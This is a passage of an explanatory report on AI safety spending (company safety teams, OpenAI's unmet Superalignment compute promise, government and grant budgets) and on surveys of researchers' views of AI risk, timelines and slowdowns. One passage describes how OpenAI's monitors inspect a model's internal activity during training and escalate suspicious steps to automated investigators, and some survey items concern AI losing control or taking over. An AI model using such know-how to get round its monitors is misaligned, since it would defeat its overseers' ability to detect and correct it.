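The doubling covers payroll taxes, benefits, offices, travel and some computing. McAleese based it on the tax returns of two nonprofits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research.

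| Company | Safety team | Cost per person | Cost at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $400,000 | $5.0 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $600,000 | $7.5 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $600,000 | $15.0 million |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $300,000 | $3.0 million |
| Total | 25–95 | – | $30.5 million |

The last column is a simple check on the result. McAleese's own model, which combines the full ranges, gave $32 million a year ($19–54 million). Anthropic's row doesn't quite follow the formula, since McAleese put the average salary there at $360,000, and twice that is $720,000. Correcting it would add $3 million at the midpoint.

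Team size affects the total more than any other number in the formula. The total would be $12.5 million if every team were at the bottom of its range and $48.5 million if every team were at the top. Replacing the multiplier of 2 with 1.6 or 3.3 gives about $24 million or $50 million. Newer headcounts give a much higher total. Olson loosely counted 373 people as safety staff at the leading companies in 2026. At $600,000 each, they would cost about $224 million a year, seven times McAleese's figure.

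The bigger problem is that a multiplier taken from small nonprofits can't capture what a company spends on computing for experiments with its own largest models. McAleese called the estimate conservative for this reason. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. If safety researchers used just 1% of that, their share would have cost $50 million, more than McAleese's central estimate for all four companies. The true total therefore depends mostly on computing costs, which the formula barely includes.

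### Promises of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

The team never received anything close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who were interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). They said OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. In May 2024, both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the remaining group of about 25 people. Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker report that the team got only around 1–2% of the company's computing power, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI has since said it still upholds the commitment.

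The wording made the promise almost impossible to check. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. OpenAI also tied the amount to the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Its data centre capacity then roughly tripled each year until 2025, according to Epoch AI, so 20% of the 2023 capacity would have been about 2% of the total two years later.

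In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring models while they use tools during training and testing takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the monitoring, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

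This figure does not mean that OpenAI now uses a fifth of its computing power for safety. If it monitored a quarter of the computing it uses to run models, the overhead would be 5% of that computing and a smaller share of the company's total. Also, monitoring is part of operating the models, whereas the 2023 promise was about research.

Even a company with full records would have trouble deciding whether some of its computing counts as safety work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on training runs for Astra, then an unreleased model, between 20 July and 6 August. Most of these runs, measured by chip use, were meant to test safety and security improvements, but they also helped OpenAI resume training a commercial model.

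What companies give up by slowing down is also hard to measure. When OpenAI restricted Astra further on 7 August, chip use for that class of model fell by another 59% within a week, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Counting all of Astra's lost chip time as a sacrifice for safety would therefore greatly overstate what OpenAI gave up.

### Government budgets

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million. According to DSIT (2025), AISI has £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and should receive £60 million in each of the following four years. DSIT describes this funding as enough to "maintain current operations" and treats the figures as a guide.

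With inflation of 2% a year, AISI's flat budget of £60 million would buy in 2029/30 what about £55 million buys in 2025/26, which is 16% less than AISI has now. The £240 million is 12% of the £2 billion that the government set aside for its wider AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

AISI also funds outside researchers. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund with grants of up to £200,000, enough for at least 25 projects. If that money comes from AISI's own budget, adding it to the £240 million would count it twice.

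A broader definition of safety could change the British total far more. UKRI, the country's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, and its strategy includes explainable AI. If a tenth of that money went to work that counts as safety under the broader definition, it would add £160 million to the total, two-thirds of AISI's budget for the same period.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024. The programme covers both systems that face unfamiliar conditions and methods for interpreting a model's internal logic. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million, so the public contribution was about $7.5 million a year. That is less than 1% of the roughly $1 billion that the NSF spends annually on computer science.

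Public funding for AI safety in the European Union is harder to separate from other research spending. Britain plans to pay £8.7 billion over four years towards EU programmes, including the research fund Horizon Europe, but DSIT does not break this sum down by subject.

EconoTimes found no figure for AI safety funding in China. Most of the key research groups there are at universities, so the state probably pays for much of the work. A survey of Chinese giving recorded 14.6 billion yuan in donations to scientific research in 2023 but gave no figure for AI safety. Nick Corvino wrote in ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". A worldwide total that leaves out China omits the funding behind the dozens of safety papers produced there each month.

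### Company grants to outsiders

Companies also pay for research by people they don't employ, and they usually announce these grants.

| Programme | Announced | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's AI safety fund | October 2023 | $10 million | Red-teaming and evaluation |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | $10 million | Technical safety, including interpretability and scalable oversight |
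| OpenAI's contribution to AISI's Alignment Project | February 2026 | $7.5 million | Independent alignment research |
| OpenAI's mental health grants | by mid-2026 | $2 million | Effects of AI on mental health |
| Thinking Machines Lab's safety grants | August 2026 | up to $50,000 each, in credits | Safety of models that anyone can download |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first four rows total $29.5 million over about three years, or 0.6% of what OpenAI alone spent on research computing in 2024. A narrow definition of AI safety would exclude the mental health grants, which drew more than 1,000 applications. The OpenAI Foundation's much larger planned donations are separate from these programmes.

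Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service, instead of cash. Its suggested topics include safeguards that survive later retraining and filters that remove hazardous material from training data. The credits are most useful to groups that already have staff, because they can't be used for salaries. They may also cost the company much less than their face value if it has spare chips. Adding them to cash grants at full value would then overstate their cost to the company, though a researcher who would otherwise have bought the computing still saves the full price.

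### From $220,000 to $64 million

McAleese estimates that universities contribute between $220,000 and $64 million a year. The low figure covers only academics connected with effective altruism, and the high figure also includes other academics whose work is relevant to safety.

Most of the gap comes from related research on subjects such as transparency and robustness. If universities spend $600 million a year on such work, someone who thinks a tenth of its value carries over to advanced AI would count $60 million, and someone who thinks a hundredth does would count $6 million. Nobody has measured that fraction. An estimate could also include the cost of campuses and of teaching future researchers, which McAleese left out.

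McAleese believed that philanthropists paid for most of the university safety groups he listed, so counting those groups again would inflate the field's total. His best guess for the remainder was about $1 million a year. Adding the National Science Foundation's $10 million brought the total for 2023 to $11 million, but Open Philanthropy funded a quarter of the foundation's programme, so consistently excluding philanthropic money would have given $8.5 million.

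The $1 million figure now looks far too low. In 2026, 804 safety papers at two big machine-learning conferences had no visible link to a safety organisation or funder on the researchers' list. If universities wrote half of them at a cost of $50,000 each, they spent about $20 million on those papers alone. The $50,000 is an assumption, but the cost per paper would have to be about $2,500 for the total to be $1 million.

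### Safety spending and AI investment

*Planning for Frontier Lab Scaling*, an online planning guide, puts global spending on AI safety at about $500 million to $1 billion a year and describes this as 100 to 600 times less than investment in capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. Those multiples would fit, for example, $100 billion for capabilities and $1 billion for safety, or $300 billion for capabilities and $500 million for safety.

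Comparisons of AI safety spending with AI investment rarely include the same kinds of cost on both sides. A safety total built from grants and estimated salaries leaves out most computing, while an investment total often includes data centres that mainly serve customers. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Not all of that is for making models more capable. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion of its roughly $9.7 billion in 2025 expenses on training models.

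Including safeguards could change the safety figure just as much. If OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2026 on computing for work that it monitors, a 20% monitoring overhead would cost $1 billion, as much as the guide's upper estimate for the whole world. The gap is also much smaller when measured by staff instead of money, since Olson's estimate of 3.4% means that about one in 29 employees at the leading companies works on safety.

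Still, safety's share of spending is probably small. Even if the guide's safety figure were ten times too low, investment would be 10 to 60 times larger than safety spending. But a small share doesn't show that useful safety work goes undone for lack of money. Some safety research needs only a few people and modest computing, however much companies spend on data centres. Safety's share can also fall while safety work expands, as it would if safety spending doubled in a year when investment tripled.

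A record of the computing power that safety researchers asked for and didn't get would be better evidence of neglect. Kahn's report on the Superalignment team is a rare example. One of Kahn's sources said a shortage of computing power stopped the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

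## Surveys of AI researchers in general

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the only long series of surveys on what AI researchers expect of the technology and whether most of them want more safety research. It put nearly identical questions to AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports the results of the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published it in October 2025, two years after the last survey.

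AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024. *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) asked for newer results, and Katja Grace, who leads the series, replied in July 2025 that they "should be out soon". They still don't seem to be out, so the newest published answers are more than three years old.

### Who answered

AI Impacts surveys every researcher it can reach who recently published at leading AI venues. In 2022 it contacted about 4,300 authors from NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 (17%) replied. In 2023 it added ICLR, two broader AI conferences and a journal. It contacted around 20,000 people that year and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15% according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Respondents from the added venues gave similar answers to those from the original two, so the broader sample probably doesn't explain the changes between 2022 and 2023.

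For each forecast, respondents matched three probabilities with three dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance that machines outperform people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that all occupations are automatable | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
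| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Respondents who want safety research to have more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner, but a smaller share of them gave a high probability to disaster. The ten-point fall in the fifth row is too large to be due to chance in samples of 559 and 2,704 people.

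### Two similar questions, 70 years apart

AI Impacts asked some respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups had to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the 2023 forecasts were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations.

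Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ by 69 years, but they point to two other differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This could explain the gap only if researchers thought a very long disruption was likely. The order of the questions seems more important. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured one of the hardest jobs to automate will probably give a later date than someone who reads only the words "every task".

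The way AI Impacts asked for probabilities also changed the answers. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that the event would happen within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For the question about tasks, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second.

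These framing effects make any single date unreliable, but comparing answers to the same question over time avoids much of the problem. From 2016 to 2022, the date for tasks moved one year earlier and the date for occupations moved 28 years later, so there was no clear change in expected timing. From 2022 to 2023, the expected time remaining fell by about 35% for both, from 37 years to 24 for tasks and from 142 to 93 for occupations. Researchers had evidently changed their minds, and the most likely reason is the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys.

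The forecasts for 32 narrower tasks moved much less, by one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers gave later dates in the newer surveys for 15 of the 18 tasks that were already in the 2016 survey, so expectations have not moved steadily towards earlier dates.

The statistical method adds further uncertainty. Respondents who gave probabilities for the next 10, 20 and 50 years gave none for 2116, which was 93 years away, so their contribution to that date comes from extending a curve fitted to their answers. In 2024 Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers with several changes to the method. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced the work along with open code, which lets anyone check how much the dates depend on the choice of curve or average. Better statistics can't remove the gap between the two questions, because the answers themselves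 differed.

### The 5% estimate

The extinction figure in the table comes from a question that asked respondents to assume machines will one day outperform people at every task, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), said that many of the survey's questions take an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and criticised this question's assumption in particular.

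The assumption does matter. Someone who thinks such machines have a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of causing disaster if they do, would put that risk at only 2.5%. But AI Impacts also asked about extinction without it. In 2023 each respondent got one of three versions:

| Event | Median probability | Respondents who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
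| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the first is one form of the second, yet its median is twice as high. The last column shows that the two groups answered much alike. People tend to give round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them answer 10% or more. For the same reason, answers could have changed since 2016 even though the median has stayed at 5%. The mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023 while the median stayed the same.

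AI Impacts' FAQ describes a 2023 experiment with a much larger framing effect. People first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then gave their answers as "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than when people answered in ordinary percentages. AI Impacts replies that someone who means 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. That seems right, but it doesn't make 5% precise, and AI Impacts recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates. The forecasts also cover permanent disempowerment, so the median for extinction alone may be lower.

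### The people who didn't reply

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part, including Dietterich, who declined after reading the questions. If researchers who doubt the danger are more likely to decline, this non-response bias makes the survey overstate the profession's concern.

A simple calculation shows how much bias it would take to change the result. Of those who replied, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%, and 42% gave less:

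58 ÷ 42 ≈ 1.4

If researchers who gave at least 5% were 1.4 times as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up only about half of all researchers, and the true median would be close to falling below 5%. A difference of that size is quite possible, since women replied at only about 66% of the average rate. Even if concerned researchers were twice as likely to reply, about 41% of the profession would still give at least 5%. Response bias could therefore easily lower the median, but many ordinary AI researchers would still take the risk seriously.

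AI Impacts also has evidence that the bias is small. It paid respondents, and its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Most usefully, people who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, and they had no obvious reason to take part to warn about AI risk.

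That check doesn't cover people who don't respond because they reject the questions. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they hadn't taken part, but only 12 answered, two of whom mentioned objections to the likely effects of such research. Some non-response may instead have lowered the average estimate of risk, because researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than average and gave higher estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that expert surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve, which could make powerful AI seem closer than the profession as a whole thinks it is.

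### More priority for safety research

AI Impacts asked AI researchers how much society should prioritise AI safety research relative to how much it does now. It defined safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities. The share answering "more" or "much more" rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022. Only 167 people answered in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the 19-point increase is about twice the margin of error. The further rise to 70% in 2023 could easily be due to chance.

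The trend is harder to interpret because respondents were comparing against current priorities. Safety's share of papers at the three main machine-learning conferences rose about fivefold between 2019 and 2023, so people who wanted "more" in 2023 were asking for more than people who gave the same answer in 2016. But few respondents probably knew how much safety research was under way. Many had also joined the field since 2016, so the trend doesn't show how many individuals changed their minds.

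Respondents can easily say they want society to do more safety research, so a better test is whether they think the work is more valuable than their own. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers about the problem that an advanced AI might give you exactly what you ask for instead of what you want. Of the respondents, 54% called this very important or among the most important problems in AI, but they generally did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. In addition, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

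Most researchers also doubted that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a typical leading AI system's choices. Sixty-one percent gave this a probability of 40% or less, and 5% gave it more than 90%.

### Why 3% and 5% don't conflict

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a survey from University College London (UCL), asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team classified 3.4% of the 3,718 answers as existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. These results seem at first to contradict AI Impacts' findings.

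UCL's 3% is the share of respondents who put existential risk first, while AI Impacts' 5% is the median probability that respondents gave for extinction. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5%, think AI-generated misinformation is nearly certain, and worry more about misinformation. If every AI researcher held these views, AI Impacts would report a median of 5% and UCL would report that nobody put existential risk first.

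AI Impacts' own results support this explanation. In 2023 it asked researchers how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. AI researchers, whose median estimate for the chance of something like extinction is 5%, worry more about misinformation.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. This goes slightly further than their question can support, because the answers don't include a person's second-greatest worry. The 3.4% figure for existential risk also depends on how they sorted the answers into 51 categories. They counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together,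 the five categories make up at most 12% of the answers, since one answer could fall into up to three categories. Existential risk would still be a minority concern, as the several kinds of misuse combined would make up nearly a quarter of the answers.

The samples also differ. The UCL team invited 99,516 people with papers on a preprint server, including scientists from other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. Its response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. 5.3% (5,318 people) finished, and the team used 4,260 of their responses. The comparable completion rate for the 2023 AI Impacts survey was 14%. The UCL team did not pay participants, and it acknowledges that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

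Researchers answered the survey in June and July 2024, so the 3% figure predates the AI advances and accidents of 2025 and 2026. Tech Brew (2025) reported on the survey in April 2025, and the paper is dated March 2026.

The survey suggests that researchers disagree about risk partly because they disagree about what AI will become. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of the others. Only 2% of the first group named hype, compared with 10% of the second. Researchers who expect general intelligence can still disagree about how it will arrive. In an AAAI survey of 475 members that O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it.

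### Panels of invited experts

Two newer projects rely on panels of experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. Participants in a Delphi study give estimates and reasons anonymously, read what the others wrote, and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 kinds of risk for the next five years.

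The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments continue as they are. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons development. With "pragmatic mitigations", they still put five risks above 10%.

These figures are far higher than AI Impacts' 5%, but they use a much wider definition of catastrophe. It includes more than a million deaths (about 0.01% of humanity), more than $100 billion in financial damage, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy. The Delphi figures are also averages, which a few very high estimates can pull up, while AI Impacts' 5% is a median.

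The estimates for separate risks also need care. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one within five years would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

The experts did not give this figure, and their answers imply a lower one because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The study works better as a ranking of risks than as a forecast of total risk. It can't show a trend because Saeri and colleagues have run it only once.

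*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. The panel, known as LEAP, also includes superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. The main weakness of separate surveys is that their results may differ because they sampled different people rather than because people changed their minds. Following a panel makes it easier to tell which happened.

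LEAP's forecasts still depend on wording. One question asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panellist could be sure that 23% of the panel will choose that scenario and still think it has almost no chance of being the right description. After readers objected, the institute corrected both its report and *Introducing LEAP*.

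In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050, and the median member of the public gave 35%. Forecasters thought a global AI-related catastrophe about five times as likely under rapid AI progress as under slow progress.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

In a 2025 LEAP survey, panellists estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. The most confident quarter gave 81% or more, and the least confident quarter gave 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, this was one of only six tasks out of 39 that researchers gave AI less than a 50% chance of achieving within ten years.

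On 20 November 2026, about a year after the LEAP survey, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). Hardly anyone on the panel can have expected a solution so soon, since at a constant annual probability, a 30% chance over 15 years is only about 2% a year, and even an 81% chance is about 10% a year.

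Forecasts about software also look too slow. In April 2026, AI could complete 80% of tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expected this length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, reports that the length of tasks models complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. If the length at 80% success grew equally fast, it would be about 7.5 hours by the end of December and would pass eight hours in January 2027. The median expert gave AI an even chance of reaching eight hours at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028.

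These misses make the 2023 forecasts a poor guide to what researchers believe now, though they don't prove that 2047 is too late for machines to outperform people at everything, which includes physical work such as wiring a house. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's account of an October 2026 event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, says it has become very hard to find tasks that AI researchers are sure AI won't manage soon. It also says that some researchers expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task before long, yet seem to live as before. This is one person's impression, but it fits the forecasting record better than the dates in the published surveys do.

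### Support for slowing down

In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In response, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed, and 39% faster progress. In the UCL survey the following year, about four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible. The two surveys don't show a rise in opposition from 35%, because someone can oppose maximum speed and still be happy with the current one.

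*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A real shift in that direction is plausible after a year of rapid progress and well-publicised accidents. But the difference between this result and the earlier 35% doesn't measure the size of that shift, because "frontier development" covers only the most advanced systems. A researcher could want to slow those while welcoming faster progress in medical imaging or robotics.

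The question's conditions also affect the answers. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they didn't have to worry about a rival company or country getting ahead. Without that assumption, the same researchers might be less willing to support a slowdown. Sampling could matter just as much, particularly if a survey drew heavily on people who work on AI safety or had signed open letters about it. Repeating the 2023 question word for word with researchers who published in the same six venues would show how much opinion has changed.

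## Surveys and public acts of people who work on AI safety

People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates of the probability of disaster than AI researchers in general. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in the field, the median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. AI Impacts found a median of 5% among AI researchers for similar outcomes. Some gap is unsurprising, since people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to take a job making it safer. It is harder to tell whether safety workers have become more or less hopeful over time, because the evidence is a few small surveys, some public statements and some resignations.

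### Two surveys nine months apart

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. Most were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI or Open Philanthropy, and some had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four people (38%) replied.

For both questions, respondents estimated how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The cause was too little technical safety research in the first question, and AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended in the second. The median answers were 20% and 30%, but individual answers varied widely. One person gave about 2% for both questions, and another gave 98% and 96%.

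These are not estimates of extinction. One respondent pointed out that a future far better than the present could still be drastically worse than the best one possible.

The five respondents known to work at Bensinger's own institute were the most pessimistic group, averaging 80% on the second question. Leaving them out would lower the overall mean from 40% to about 35%, so they explain only a small part of the high result. Bensinger had expected more pessimism. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like the first question, but only 11 of the 19 who fitted that description did.

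Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021) had surveyed a similar group in August 2020 for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. Of the 135 safety and governance researchers they contacted, 75 (56%) replied. The median estimate for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time, was 10%. That is a third of the median for Bensinger's second question, even though the 2020 question also covered deliberate misuse and so should have produced a higher number.

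Safety researchers probably didn't become three times as worried in nine months, and the people who ran the two surveys discussed several other explanations for the gap. MIRI staff were 5 of the 27 people who gave an affiliation in 2021, compared with 1 of 43 in 2020. Clarke and colleagues offered a list of answers, with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low estimates seem normal. Bensinger let people write any number, but some of them knew he was pessimistic. None of these differences seems large enough to explain the whole gap, though together they might.

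### What researchers think their colleagues believe

In spring 2024 AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research of its own, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. It recruited nearly all of them through a post on the web forum LessWrong, so there is no response rate (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). Most respondents were under 30, and about 40% had worked on alignment for two years or more. One reader thought the group was more junior than the phrase "alignment researchers" suggests, and that many probably did not have full-time jobs in the field.

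Respondents rated their agreement with various statements on a five-point scale. They most often chose "somewhat disagree" for the claim that current research was on track to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. Roughly two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development. Respondents considered evaluation and interpretability the most promising kinds of research and theoretical work the least promising.

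Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluation and interpretability are popular because progress in them is quick and easy to measure, and they argue for more work on neglected approaches. Their company pursues such approaches, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The survey supports the claim that researchers were dissatisfied with the field's overall direction, but it can't show that the neglected approaches are better.

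The survey's most original feature was that respondents rated many statements twice, once for themselves and once for the alignment community as a whole. They predicted accurately which research directions their colleagues favoured, but they were wrong about several other views:

| Subject | What respondents themselves thought | What they thought the community believed |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | Most expect it |
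| Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research | Compatible | Incompatible |
| High intelligence | Less important than they thought others believed | About 2.5 times as highly valued as it was |

A likely reason is that researchers learn about each other's views from what people write and say in public, and someone who expects AGI within three years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in twenty. If so, an outsider who judges the field by its most visible members will make the same mistake.

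Part of the gap could also come from the sample. Respondents guessed the views of the whole community, but Berg and colleagues could compare those guesses only with the views of people who answered a post on LessWrong. If senior researchers expected AGI sooner and mostly ignored the survey, some of the guesses may have been more accurate than they seemed.

### The 2026 summit

The newest survey covers attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for people who lead work on existential risk. The 59 published responses come only from those who agreed to share their answers.

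The question about extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 didn't mention AI, so the answers also cover causes such as nuclear war. The middle half of the estimates ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. Respondents disagreed about what would count as disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction alone below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, and said such a future would not necessarily be bad.

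The median respondent gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2033. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. Several people said they would have given earlier dates for computer-based work alone.

The most surprising answers were about where to direct more money and staff. The organisers listed 14 areas of work and asked people to choose up to three that were most important to direct "significantly more resources to". Only 15% of the 58 people who answered chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth. The top choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States.

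The question was about additional resources, so some of the 85% may have considered technical research the most valuable work in the field but thought it already got a reasonable amount of money. In their written memos, attendees also broadly agreed that the field was short of talent rather than funding, which would make extra money for research less useful.

Technical research also did less badly than its ranking suggests. If all 58 people had picked three of the 14 areas at random, about 12 people (21%) would have picked each area. About nine picked technical research. A difference of three could easily be due to chance, so the result is better evidence that attendees wanted more political work than that they had turned against technical work.

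Respondents also rated whether the community should direct more or fewer resources towards particular risks, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average was +0.78 for the risk of people using AI to seize power and −0.14 for the risk of misaligned AI taking over. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for the misaligned AI risk, while those who expected it later leaned towards fewer.

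One critic objected that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for their shared outlook. Several memos the organisers recommended had also argued for more attention to people seizing power with AI. The critic thought the survey presented the agreement of one circle, which accounted for perhaps 30% of the thinking on AI safety, as the view of the field's leaders. A second commenter named five schools of thought that might be missing, including academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

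The first critic also found the question about risks unclear. Some respondents probably wanted every kind of work to grow and gave only positive scores. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one risk meant less for another. A small negative average like −0.14 could come from mixing the two interpretations.

The organiser accepted that the attendees were a selected group but thought this fair for an event about existential risk. Soon after the memos went online, the organisers started ranking them by attendees' votes, and some of the memos they had recommended did poorly. The organiser also thought that many people had answered before reading the memos, but didn't have full data on this. Comparing early and late answers would have been a simple way to check whether the memos influenced them. Even if they did not, the choice of attendees would still limit how far the results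 apply to the wider field.

### Is there a trend?

| Survey | Answers | Risk in the question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% |
| May 2021 | 44 | Future drastically worse because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended | 30% |
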